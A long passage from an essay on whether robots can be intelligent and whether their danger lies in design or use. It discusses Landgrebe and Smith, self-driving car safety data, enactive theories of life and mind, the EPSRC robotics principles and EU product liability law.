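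Therefore engineers cannot build an intelligent agent, even one as intelligent as a bee.

The 2021 paper allows that a fundamental transformation of mathematics and physics might change this. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith are firmer, and compare a machine with general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. They also apply their argument to the brain, claiming that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human nervous system in software. This would require a model that predicts what the nervous system will do, and they conclude that no such model is possible because the system is complex. This is the closest they come to premise 4 of the method argument, because they also think that a machine would have to copy the mind. But the objection in the method argument is that engineers don't model cognition, whereas Landgrebe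 and Smith think that engineers would fail if they tried.

A system that is not ergodic can still be modelled. If you balance a marble on a ridge between two valleys, it will roll into one of them and stay there. You could watch it forever without learning about the other valley, but if you released a thousand marbles, some would end up in each. The marble is not ergodic, yet a physics student could easily model it. Computers depend on non-ergodic systems. A hard disk stores each binary digit by magnetising a patch of metal in one of two directions, and the data would be lost if the patches kept switching between them.

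Step 4 is based on a real difficulty. The future contains things the training data did not, which is a good reason to expect a trained machine to make mistakes. We can only find out how many it makes, and how serious they are, by testing it.

### Whether a rough model is enough

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) asks why anyone would need an exact model of a street, which nobody has. He quotes a passage in which Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Human drivers do not have that reliability either. Rapaport thinks the important statistic is whether total serious accidents fall, even if the cars have some accidents of a kind that people don't. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith often write about what is impossible with *existing* mathematics, which does not rule out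 what later mathematics might do.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the errors of such models grow with time, as weather forecasts show. The errors do grow, but a robot can correct them by taking new measurements. Suppose a car's error about a cyclist's position doubles every second. An error of one centimetre would grow to about ten metres in ten seconds. If the car measures the position again every tenth of a second, the error grows by only 7% before the next measurement corrects it.

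The car does not need a new variable for every new thing in the road either. Its laser scanner sends out the same pattern of pulses whether they hit a lorry, a flock of birds or a sofa, just as a person's eyes have a fixed set of receptors. This does not guarantee that the car will react sensibly to the sofa.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon asks whether people could pass the same test. He argues that "coping" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the world, people do not cope. We cannot tell whether it will rain on our street at three o'clock a month from now, so we pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If coping means muddling through like this, nobody has shown that a computer cannot do it with similar rules of thumb.

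A defender could answer that people do not need a model because nobody built them from one. That would exempt brains from the argument, but it concedes that a thing can cope with complex surroundings even if nobody has an adequate model of it. The argument then depends on step 2, the claim that engineers can build only what they can model. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) replies that "we build stuff we don't understand all the time". Landgrebe and Smith would say that a trained network is still a model, reached indirectly by its makers. In that case a network that succeeds is an adequate model, and we cannot show in advance by mathematics alone that there will never be one.

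Their argument is stronger when it concerns emulating brains. Astral Codex Ten mentions the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them, but in 2023 still could not model the worm's behaviour. Simon, however, distinguishes between copying one brain and building something of the same type. Nobody can predict which houses a hurricane will hit, but a program can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do. A program might likewise reach a human level of intelligence without predicting what any particular person will choose. The machines that now drive and hold conversations also do so without emulating brains.

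### Conversation machines and self-driving cars

In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that a machine that learns from recorded conversations would fail in the next conversation or one soon after, in a way that showed it could not meet basic human expectations. They described a machine that could keep up spontaneous, human-like responses over a longer period as "unreachable", and noted that chatbots still could not smoothly book a room or a flight. Their book came out in August 2022. *In Our Own Image* (2024) points out that this was only a few months before ChatGPT.

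Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and judges in a Turing test have picked one as the human more often than they picked the actual humans. Agents built on such models can book rooms and flights. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) examines the disagreement about whether passing the test shows intelligence. That question is separate from the prediction that machines could not keep up a conversation, which was wrong. Models still make mistakes that few people would, such as describing in detail a book that does not exist, but people talk to them for hours anyway.

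The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the core argument and a chapter on why machines will not master human language. According to the description at The Portobello Bookshop, it also applies the argument to models like ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith originally claimed that training data for conversation could never be adequate, but for a great many conversations it evidently is. A defender can say that these models only reproduce patterns from an enormous body of text and understand none of it, which may be true but is a different claim.

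Landgrebe and Smith's other example is a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco traffic or on the mountain passes around Lake Tahoe. They imagine birds flying low over the road while a child runs after a ball, or a confused pedestrian stumbling across in thick fog. They argue that because such things can happen at any time, engineers cannot collect adequate training data or define an adequate reward.

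Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells driverless rides in 14 cities, including San Francisco, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). State data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. According to company figures in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026), they were in 841 fewer injury crashes over more than 271 million miles than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the same result as a percentage. Together, the figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared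 with about 1,025 for human drivers.

Hubbard also reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. This may explain part of the difference, since an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. It is much less likely to explain the improvement for people outside the car, and Loupia notes that the improvement was greater for pedestrians and cyclists. Landgrebe and Smith were worried about pedestrians and cyclists because they are the least predictable people on the road.

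The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, because crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. These are reasons to doubt the exact percentage, but only a very large error in the data could hide an inability to cope with traffic.

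Waymo maps its streets in advance and has remote staff who can advise a car that gets stuck, so a defender might add that people have partly arranged the surroundings to suit the machine, as Floridi describes. But the maps don't show where cyclists will be, and Landgrebe and Smith count a self-driving car as an agent in an open environment. Success in city driving is weaker evidence that a car could handle a mountain pass in a snowstorm. Still, in San Francisco a logic system copes with surroundings full of complex systems, which they argue it cannot do. The car may do this without thinking, but their definition of intelligence does not require thought.

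### Something at stake

Landgrebe and Smith have another argument that does not depend on models. It answers Chalmers, who thought that people could repeat what evolution had done. They say that evolution worked through a drive to survive and reproduce, which every living thing has and nobody knows how to engineer. A similar idea is central to the enactive view.

The view takes its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Varela had earlier worked with the biologist Humberto Maturana on what they called autopoiesis, or self-production. A bacterium is the standard example. Its membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes use energy from food to make new membrane and new enzymes. If this process stops, the bacterium falls apart. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium whether or not anyone interprets it that way, and when the bacterium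 swims towards sugar, it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A Roomba that drives back to its dock looks a little like this. But its plastic and metal don't depend on what it does to stay intact. If it runs out of power on the way, it will sit on the carpet undamaged until someone charges it.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added that a living thing must sense when it is nearing its limits and act before it reaches them. Otherwise it could only be alive or dead, and nothing could be going better or worse for it. Moss reports that Di Paolo calls survival the "mother value of all values" but also thinks an organism's habits and preferences go beyond survival and make up "a specific way of life".

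Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied these ideas to robots in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). They hold that, besides having a body with sensors and motors like those of the robots that Hoffmann and Pfeifer study, a system must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing. It must also regulate its interactions with its surroundings so that it stays viable.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger drew the most sceptical conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024). He argued that an organism sets its own goals and has to work out what its problems are, while an algorithm receives its target and well-defined problems from somebody else. Cells also lack the separation between software and hardware that engineers maintain in computers. On this view, a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same defect as Deep Blue, because nothing it calculated would help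 to keep it in existence.

The enactive view explains well how a mistake can be a mistake for the system itself and not only for its users, but it is less clear that thinking requires this. A prisoner on hunger strike can reason well about politics while acting against her own survival. Moss gives examples from other animals. Salmon exhaust themselves to death in order to breed, and some male spiders offer themselves as food to the females. This behaviour plainly has an aim other than staying alive. Moss concludes that the account must include reproduction as well as survival. But if an animal's aims can come from whatever process shaped it, and can even destroy it, we need a further reason to think that training could not give a robot aims.

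A supporter of the enactive view can answer that all these aims grew out of living bodies with needs, and that without such bodies nothing would ever have mattered to anyone. This is a plausible account of how aims arose, but it does not show that they can have no other origin. Similarly, the history of flight before the balloons of 1783 did not show that only animals could fly.

Di Paolo's own work suggests another origin. Moss reports his idea that habits could give an autonomous machine a basis for meaning and intentions. A habit, a little like an organism, lasts only if its own activity keeps renewing it. In 2000 Di Paolo tested a related idea on simulated robots with two light sensors. He used artificial evolution to produce robots that approached lights and kept the activity of their artificial neurons within certain limits. When the activity left those limits, the connections between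 the neurons began to change. After he swapped the left and right sensors, the robots at first turned away from the lights, which disturbed their neurons. After a long period of change, they approached the lights again.

The robots had never encountered this problem during their evolution, and they solved it by restoring their own internal balance. But Di Paolo had chosen the limits that defined this balance, and a neuron that stayed outside them would not have been harmed.

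Unlike Jaeger, Moss concludes that robots without genes or biological bodies will lack human goals, so their intelligence will differ from ours. A robot minding children might call out to a child to stop running without understanding, as a parent does, that running is fun and good for the child. That is a reasonable worry about using robots for childcare, but Block's Martian example shows that an intelligence unlike ours is still intelligence.

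### Robots that look after themselves

Roboticists have tried giving machines something like feelings for practical reasons. Moss describes Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks's robot Kismet, which showed artificial disgust by signalling that it rejected an unwanted stimulus. Breazeal and Brooks claimed that Kismet's emotions directed its attention and set its priorities in a similar way to an animal's, but not that they were the same as an animal's. Moss calls such emotions shallow.

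In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist known for his work on emotion, proposed making robots from soft materials full of sensors that register pressure, heat and tearing. Engineers usually make robots tough, so little that happens to a robot matters to it. The soft robot would have to keep its own condition within a safe range, much as a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar, a process called homeostasis. It would judge events by whether they helped or harmed it. Man and Damasio thought a robot that had to protect itself in this way might behave more intelligently in new situations.

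Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had shown in 2014 how to build such concerns into reinforcement learning. In a simple version, the distance from a healthy state is

D = (h* − h)²

where h is the present value of some bodily condition and h* is its ideal value. The reward for an action is D before the action minus D after it. Suppose a robot's motor works best at 40 degrees and has reached 70, so D is 900. If the robot rests and the motor cools to 60, D falls to 400 and the reward is 500. If it keeps lifting boxes and the motor heats up to 80, D rises to 1,600 and the reward is −700. Nobody has to tell this robot when to rest.

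Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a related idea in 2022 with a neural network that sorted pictures of digits or clothes. How the network classified a picture could raise or lower its own learning rate, so classifying pictures correctly helped it keep learning well. The researchers kept changing which label went with which pictures. This vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. The experiment did not involve a robot or a real danger, but it suggests that vulnerability can be useful.

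A robot that rests to protect its motor has something at stake, if only a little. Jaeger could object that the engineers chose the 40 degrees. But our 37 degrees came from evolution, and a fever is still bad for us. The source of the number matters less than whether departing from it does real harm. A motor that gets too hot burns out, whereas nothing really went wrong in Di Paolo's simulation.

It still does not make its own parts, and a strict supporter of the enactive view will say that intelligence requires doing so. But self-maintenance comes in degrees. A patient on dialysis depends on a machine to clean her blood, and this does not make her less able to think. If a robot repaired its own skin and ordered and fitted its own spare parts, it would be hard to say what it still lacked, other than a chemistry like ours.

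### Robots made of living cells

Some machines already have the chemistry of living things. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard described xenobots, which they built from the cells of frog embryos. A program assembled random bodies from simulated blocks of passive skin and contracting heart muscle. It tested how far each body could travel, kept the best, varied them and tested again. Blackiston then shaped living tissue by hand to match the most promising designs. The xenobots were less than a millimetre across and lived for about a week on the yolk stored in their cells. Some moved much as they had in simulation, and they closed up again after being cut. In 2021 the team reported that xenobots could push loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new xenobots.

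Xenobots have no program in the usual sense, so they count as robots only loosely. But they are artefacts, and their makers used a purely engineering method, without modelling cognition. Even if intelligence requires life, an engineered artefact can be alive, so the enactive view is not an objection to engineering as such.

They are also a problem for Landgrebe and Smith. Living cells are complex systems, and the team had only a crude simulation of them made of blocks, which was good enough to design a body that moved. A defender can fairly say that the team borrowed living cells and did not engineer life itself. But Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody can design such systems without an adequate model, so either the crude model was adequate or the designers did not need an adequate model.

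It is harder for the enactive view to explain what being alive adds. A xenobot has no nerve cells and does little more than drift, spin and push, while a Waymo car can drive through a crowded city. It would be strange to say that the xenobot is closer to being intelligent. Supporters can reply that life is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, so neither machine is intelligent. That reply is consistent, but the comparison does not support the claim that life is necessary, because the car does much more without being alive.

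Living cells that control a robot do not necessarily have a stake in what it does, either. In 2008 Kevin Warwick's team at the University of Reading grew tens of thousands of rat neurons in a dish and connected them to a small wheeled robot. Signals from its sonar stimulated the neurons, and their activity steered it away from walls. The neurons could die from an incubator fault or a lack of nutrients, but they were no worse off if the robot hit a wall. The robot that rests its overheated motor has no living parts, but its behaviour affects whether it will go on working. By the enactive view's own reasoning, that should count for more than being made of living cells.

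## The claim that the danger lies in how robots are used

Whether or not a robot can be intelligent, it can crush a hand or film someone undressing. According to the use claim, the danger lies in how people use robots and not in the robots themselves. People who say this may mean any of three more specific things:

- Artefacts have no values of their own. They are neither good nor bad in themselves, and only their uses are (value neutrality).
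- Robots have no aims of their own.
- People alone are responsible for what robots do.

The claim about use doesn't follow from any of these. A car with faulty brakes has no values or aims, and if it hits someone, we hold a person or a company responsible, not the car. But the faulty brakes endanger even a careful driver.

A supporter could count carelessness in making the brakes as part of "use". Since people design and make every artefact, the claim would then mean only that people cause the dangers of the things they make. It becomes interesting when it means that the danger comes from owners and operators. Bryson and Kime's wording is close to this, since they blame misuse "by the people who control them".

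### Fear of the machine's motives

Bryson and Kime support the claim by explaining why people fear machines. They think moral obligation depends largely on identifying with others. We feel most obliged to our families, then to neighbours and other people we recognise as like ourselves. Animals resemble us more than anything else does, so people have defined humanity by what animals lack, such as language, mathematics and reason. When a machine shows one of these abilities, we identify with it too much. We then assume it shares the rest of our psychology, including our desire for power, and we worry about its motives while overlooking careless or malicious owners.

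Their example is Deep Blue. A human chess player may enjoy feeling powerful, but nothing in Deep Blue's program represents power or human society, except perhaps the numbers that give the values of the pieces.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls a meeting of British academics who agreed that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma, together with people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. She thought companies and governments could exploit this confusion by presenting robots as responsible for human lives. For instance, a hospital whose robot had injured a patient might prefer to discuss the robot's decision rather than who had skipped its maintenance.

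This is plausible, and Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted privacy to talk to ELIZA, is a good example of over-identification. But it explains only why people might fear machines even without a good reason, and can't show that there is no good reason. Similarly, some snakes are venomous, even though humans may have evolved a fear of snakes that also makes them jump at garden hoses.

Bryson and Kime also argue that machines can do harm without motives. They cite the internet worm of 1988, created by Robert Morris, a graduate student who wanted copies of his program on as many computers as possible. It overloaded thousands of machines, although neither Morris nor the worm intended this. They write that worms no more intend to outcompete other programs for a computer's resources "than a bomb intends to destroy a city".

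The Morris worm shows that a program can do harm without motives, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that the danger lies in use. Nobody controlled the worm after Morris released it, and much of the damage came from one design decision. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it was set to install another anyway, and the copies piled up. Morris was certainly careless, but some of that carelessness was in how he designed the worm.

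Bryson and Kime's credit card example supports their claim better. Card companies use machine learning to spot unusual spending. An employee then phones the customer to ask about it, so the program's output doesn't lead directly to an arrest. The same program would be far more dangerous if the police acted on every alert, so much of the danger here does depend on use. Bryson and Kime recommend similar checks for any system we can meaningfully describe as having motives or common sense. They would take the precautions we already take against human error, such as auditing.

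### Unintelligent carers and soldiers

After Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", Floridi (2016) replied in the Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* that computers lack even the intelligence of a mouse. He wrote that his Roomba would clean better and better but would never book a holiday for itself with his credit card. He concluded that "humans, and not smart machines, are the problem".

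Floridi's holiday example is less reassuring than it was in 2016, because software agents can now book rooms and flights, though they do it for their owners. His practical advice holds up better. He wanted people to avoid serious mistakes in "the design and use of our technologies", and he quoted Winston Churchill's remark that we shape our buildings and then they shape us. He therefore blames people in general, including designers, which is a weaker and more defensible position than the claim that the danger lies only in use.

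Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, agreed that robots were unintelligent and found this alarming. He saw the danger as people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reports that he had spent six months reading US Air Force plans and feared armed robots that would decide where, when and whom to kill. The laws of war require soldiers to tell combatants from civilians and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military advantage. Sharkey said that robots could not make this distinction and that no software could make one proportional.

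Sharkey worried about robots in care as well as in war. GlobalSpec's *Why AI is a Dangerous Dream* (2009) repeats New Scientist's description of the future he feared, one of "unintelligent, unfeeling robot carers and soldiers". *Interview with Robotics expert Noel Sharkey* (johannes, 2009), a post on the blog monochrom, reproduces an answer in which he said that robotics exploits our tendency to see machines as animals, for example with silicone faces that seem to show empathy. A family might leave a frail parent alone with such a robot for too long because it seems to care.

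Sharkey partly supports the claim that the danger lies in how robots are used. He was happy for robots to clean floors, harvest crops and disarm bombs, so it matters a great deal which job people give them. But even a well-meaning officer who follows the manual exactly can't make a robot distinguish a farmer with a hoe from a soldier with a rifle, so the danger comes from the job and the robot's limits together. If Sharkey is right, denying that robots are intelligent should make us more worried about some of them.

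### Five principles for roboticists

The best-known official statement that robots are tools comes from a meeting held in September 2010 by two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The group put its rules online in 2011, and they later appeared in a journal as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, explain. Alan Winfield, who made the forecast about 2029, was one of the group. The five principles are, in slightly shortened form:

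1. Robots are multi-use tools. Nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing laws, rights and freedoms, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Their designers should use processes that assure their safety and security.
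4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Their design should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and it should be plain that they are machines.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics partly because they govern the behavior of robots, when the law should apply to the people who design, sell and use them. For the fifth principle, the group suggested a register like the British one for cars, so that an injured person would know where to start. They also decided that no robot should carry weapons to protect itself, not even a built-in taser to deter thieves.

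Boden and colleagues wrote that robots are "just tools" and that if one breaks the law, the responsibility always lies with one or more human beings. This is the third version of the use claim, that people alone are responsible. But four of their five principles are about design, so they evidently thought that people could build robots badly as well as use them badly. Their text therefore doesn't support the view that the danger comes only from owners and operators. The first principle also makes an exception for national security, which is where Sharkey saw the most urgent danger.

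Making people responsible does not make robots safe. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that if humans are responsible and robots are not, using robots replaces responsible agents with machines that are not responsible. A night nurse who sees a patient struggling for breath has a duty to act and can lose her job if she ignores it. If a robot takes over her shift, the duty passes to people who may be asleep in another town, and being able to blame someone afterwards does little to help the patient.

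### Prescott's reply

Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, accuses the group of treating what most robots are now as what all robots must be. He readily accepts the first principle's description of robots as multi-use tools, but in the commentary they become "just tools", which rules out their being anything else as well. A robot companion, for example, might be both a tool and something with which a person has a relationship. Likewise, according to the commentary on the fourth principle, a robot can give only an *impression* of real intelligence, but Prescott sees no reason to assume in advance that machines can't be truly intelligent.

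He separates what robots are from how people see them. This gives four possible situations, each with its own ethical problems.

| | People see robots as just tools | People see robots as having minds |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots are just tools** | Makers and users must take responsibility, and must not mislead people by deceptive design | People may love a robot or think it is suffering, even when they can see that it is a machine |
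| **Robots have some significant mental capacities** | People may create something that can suffer and treat it as a tool | People will have to live alongside a new kind of mind |

Prescott says that the EPSRC principles deal only with the case where robots are just tools and people see them that way. The group that wrote the principles assumed that people will see robots for what they are if designers are honest. Prescott doubts this. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes saw them as characters with motives, though nobody had deceived them about the shapes. Some Japanese owners have mourned their Sony robot dogs, which they presumably knew were machines. So putting a bar code on a robot, one of the ideas the group considered, may not prevent much attachment.

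Whether anything belongs in the bottom row depends on questions about minds, and the method argument has not shown that the row must stay empty. Prescott also warns that if we are convinced robots are just tools, we may miss early signs that a machine is improving itself beyond our control.

A defender of the principles could answer that "robots are tools" is advice about what to build. Prescott notes that Bryson has argued for avoiding robots whose mental capacities would give us duties towards them. This policy is coherent and would keep us in the top row of Prescott's table if everyone followed it. But then the statement can't also serve as evidence that robots have no such capacities, because somebody might still build one that does. Prescott is right about the slide, but his table is a weaker objection to the claim that people are responsible, since parents are responsible for small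 children, who have minds.

### Whether artefacts have values

The remaining version of the claim is value neutrality, which the philosopher Joseph Pitt defended in a 2014 essay whose title begins with the slogan "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". For Pitt, a value is what a person or group endorses and is moved to act by. He argued that a bridge doesn't endorse anything, and that if you examine one you will find stone and steel, with a certain height and weight, but no values. He added that so many people make decisions about a large artefact that we couldn't say whose values it supposedly contains.

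Langdon Winner argued the opposite in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He thought that some artefacts settle a political question by their design, and that others practically require a certain kind of politics. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command, whatever the country that owns it would prefer.

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes gave a more exact account in *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014). Roughly, an artefact embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and its design allows it to do so when people use it properly. A dike designed to protect a town embodies safety on this account, even if the town later neglects it and floods. Their account answers Pitt's question about where to look by locating the value in the relation between the designers' intentions and what the artefact can do.

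Much of this dispute is about words. Pitt can agree that the dike's shape keeps the water out and still decline to call that a value in the dike. Who is right hardly matters to the question of danger, because a thing without values, such as an avalanche, can still be dangerous.

Value neutrality supports the use claim only in the stronger sense that an artefact's design does not affect how much harm people do with it. We can test this by changing the artefact while keeping the users and their habits the same. If the amount of harm changes, some of the danger was in the artefact.

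### A pistol, a low bridge and a care robot

The slogan about guns is right that use matters a great deal, since the same pistol can lie in a drawer for decades or kill someone. Boden and colleagues compare guns with knives, which can spread butter or stab people. But a pistol has few uses apart from shooting, and its design affects who gets shot even when people handle it the same way. In 1991 the US General Accounting Office estimated that two devices, a child-proof safety and an indicator that shows when a gun is loaded, could prevent 31% of accidental deaths from firearms. In 2017 the manufacturer SIG Sauer offered to modify its P320 pistol after tests showed that it could fire when dropped at certain angles.

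Winner's most famous example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He relied on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who had them built. According to Caro, Moses kept the bridges low so that buses could not pass under them, which made it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers to reach his beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the law already banned buses from the parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges. But Caro's source, one of Moses's aides, had said that a bridge is harder to tear down than a law is to change. The historian Thomas Campanella later compared clearances and found that the bridges on one of Moses's Long Island parkways were on average more than a foot lower than those on two parkways north of the city.

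We may never be sure what Moses intended. For van de Poel and Kroes, his intention determines whether the bridges embody exclusion, but it makes no difference to a family whose bus can't fit under one. The bridge blocks the bus even if nobody misuses it.

Another low bridge tests the use claim more directly. A railway bridge in Durham, North Carolina, had a clearance of 11 feet 8 inches, and more than a hundred lorries hit it between 2008 and 2019, despite warning signs and flashing lights. Every crash was a driver's mistake, so a supporter of the use claim would blame the drivers. Crashes became less frequent after the railway raised the bridge by eight inches in 2019, although the drivers were no better than before.

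In their commentary on the second principle, Boden and colleagues imagine a care robot that collects information about a vulnerable person day and night and sends it to a hospital. Suppose it sends video. A different robot could analyse the video on board, delete it after a minute and call a nurse only if the patient fell. With the same patient and nurses, only the first design lets strangers watch her wash. It does so even when used as intended, because it is designed to record her.

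Pitt would say that neither robot has any values. Van de Poel and Kroes could say that both embody care for the patient's health, and that the second may also embody respect for her privacy. Boden and colleagues, more practically, suggest that designers provide off-switches and that people keep the data only for a limited time. Use still matters, since one hospital might look at the recordings only in an emergency and another might sell them to an insurer. But a patient whose robot has no off-switch depends entirely on the hospital to handle the recordings responsibly.

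The strong form of neutrality fails in all of these cases. Design and use usually both contribute to the harm, and it is often impossible to say how much is due to each, just as we can't say how much of a fire is due to the match and how much to the oxygen.

### Defect and misuse in law

Courts still have to assign responsibility, because an injured person needs to know who will pay. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, makes manufacturers liable for harm that their defective products cause and explicitly counts software as a product. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this includes AI systems and ends a long argument about whether software was a product. He also stresses that manufacturers are liable even if they were careful.

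Bryson and Kime trace the danger to carelessness or malevolence, but under the directive a product can be defective without either. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger lies only in how robots are used. However, only people and organisations can be liable, not the robot. European law therefore combines the view that only people are responsible with the view that some dangers are in the product.

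A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including the design, the instructions, the needs of the intended users and any reasonably foreseeable use. The boundary between defect and misuse depends heavily on which uses are reasonably foreseeable. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to foreseeable "use and misuse". The final article mentions only use, but according to the directive's preamble this can include misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Manufacturers are therefore expected to plan for some human failings.

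Suppose a household robot spills boiling water on its owner. If a software update had weakened its grip, the manufacturer would be liable, even if the robot worked properly when it left the factory. The manufacturer would also be liable if it still controlled the software and had failed to supply a necessary safety update. If a visitor had also knocked the robot's arm, the manufacturer would still owe the owner full compensation. If the owner had taped over the camera, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation. If another firm had substantially rebuilt the robot to carry heavier pans and resold it, that firm would also count as a manufacturer.

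Now suppose the robot works perfectly and its owner orders it to pour the water over her husband. A court might ask whether people are entitled to expect a household robot to refuse such an order, even though this looks like pure misuse. That expectation will seem more reasonable as robots become more capable.

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could be almost impossible if a neural network controls the robot, since even its makers may not know why its grip weakened. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link, provided the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Governments may opt out of that defence,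 and *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

The directive does not cover every danger that comes from design. A bridge is not a product under the directive because it is not movable. The care robot is a product, but the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It does not cover unwanted recording, so a patient who objected to the video would have to rely mainly on data-protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

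The new rules cover only products first supplied or first used in the EU after 8 December 2026, so robots already on the market stay under the older rules. The original text had "after 9 December", which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrects. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and not all of them will be ready. In late summer, Reed Smith listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but according to Januschewsky, Austria still had no government bill on 4 December.

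National law still largely governs careless use by people other than the manufacturer. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove claims based on somebody's fault, including the fault of a business using an AI system, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament that October in which Socialists and Greens wanted liability rules back, while a leading centre-right member thought the EU's AI Act was enough.

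The division between defect and misuse is hardest to apply to robots that keep learning after people buy them. After a few months in a flat, a robot might learn that its quickest route to the kitchen passes just behind the spot where a toddler likes to sit on the floor. The owner hasn't misused it, and no engineer chose the route. The manufacturer may still be liable, because a court deciding whether the robot is defective has to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning.

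## Whether a machine without intelligence can be dangerous in itself

The household robot that learned to pass close behind a toddler could hurt the child even if it does not think. Yet people often argue that because robots are not intelligent, the danger lies only in how people use them. The full argument has three premises.

1. Today's robots are not intelligent.
2. Only an intelligent thing has aims of its own.
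3. Only a thing with aims of its own can be a source of danger.

Therefore robots are not a source of danger, and any danger comes from the people who use them.

The method argument was meant to establish the first premise. The second is plausible if having an aim requires a thought about what one wants. The third is false, because an old boiler can be dangerous in itself without having any aims.

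### A boiler and a robot arm

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack in a riveted seam, where an inspector could not see it. The boiler had no aims, and its operators were using it as intended, to heat the building. Massachusetts responded with rules for building boilers, and American engineers later wrote a national code.

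Robots have also killed people without any intent. In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Baunatal, Germany, grabbed a worker and crushed him against a metal plate. In *Robots can't kill you*, Chrisley (2015) objected to the headlines about the death, because a robot can kill only in the sense that "a hurricane (or a car, or a gun) can kill". He is right that the robot did not murder anyone, but his hurricane example also shows that something can be dangerous without anyone using it.

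Deaths like this are rare. Larry Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 in 26 years. Robots fixed in one place were involved in 83% of them. In 78%, the robot struck the worker while running under its own power, often during maintenance. Nathan Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched the severe injury reports that American employers filed from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents. Fixed robots caused 66 injuries, mainly lost fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27, mainly broken legs and feet. Neither study gives the risk per robot, and the second leaves out states that run their own safety programmes.

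Most of these robots were probably poor candidates for intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, typical industrial robots "blindly follow completely defined scripts".

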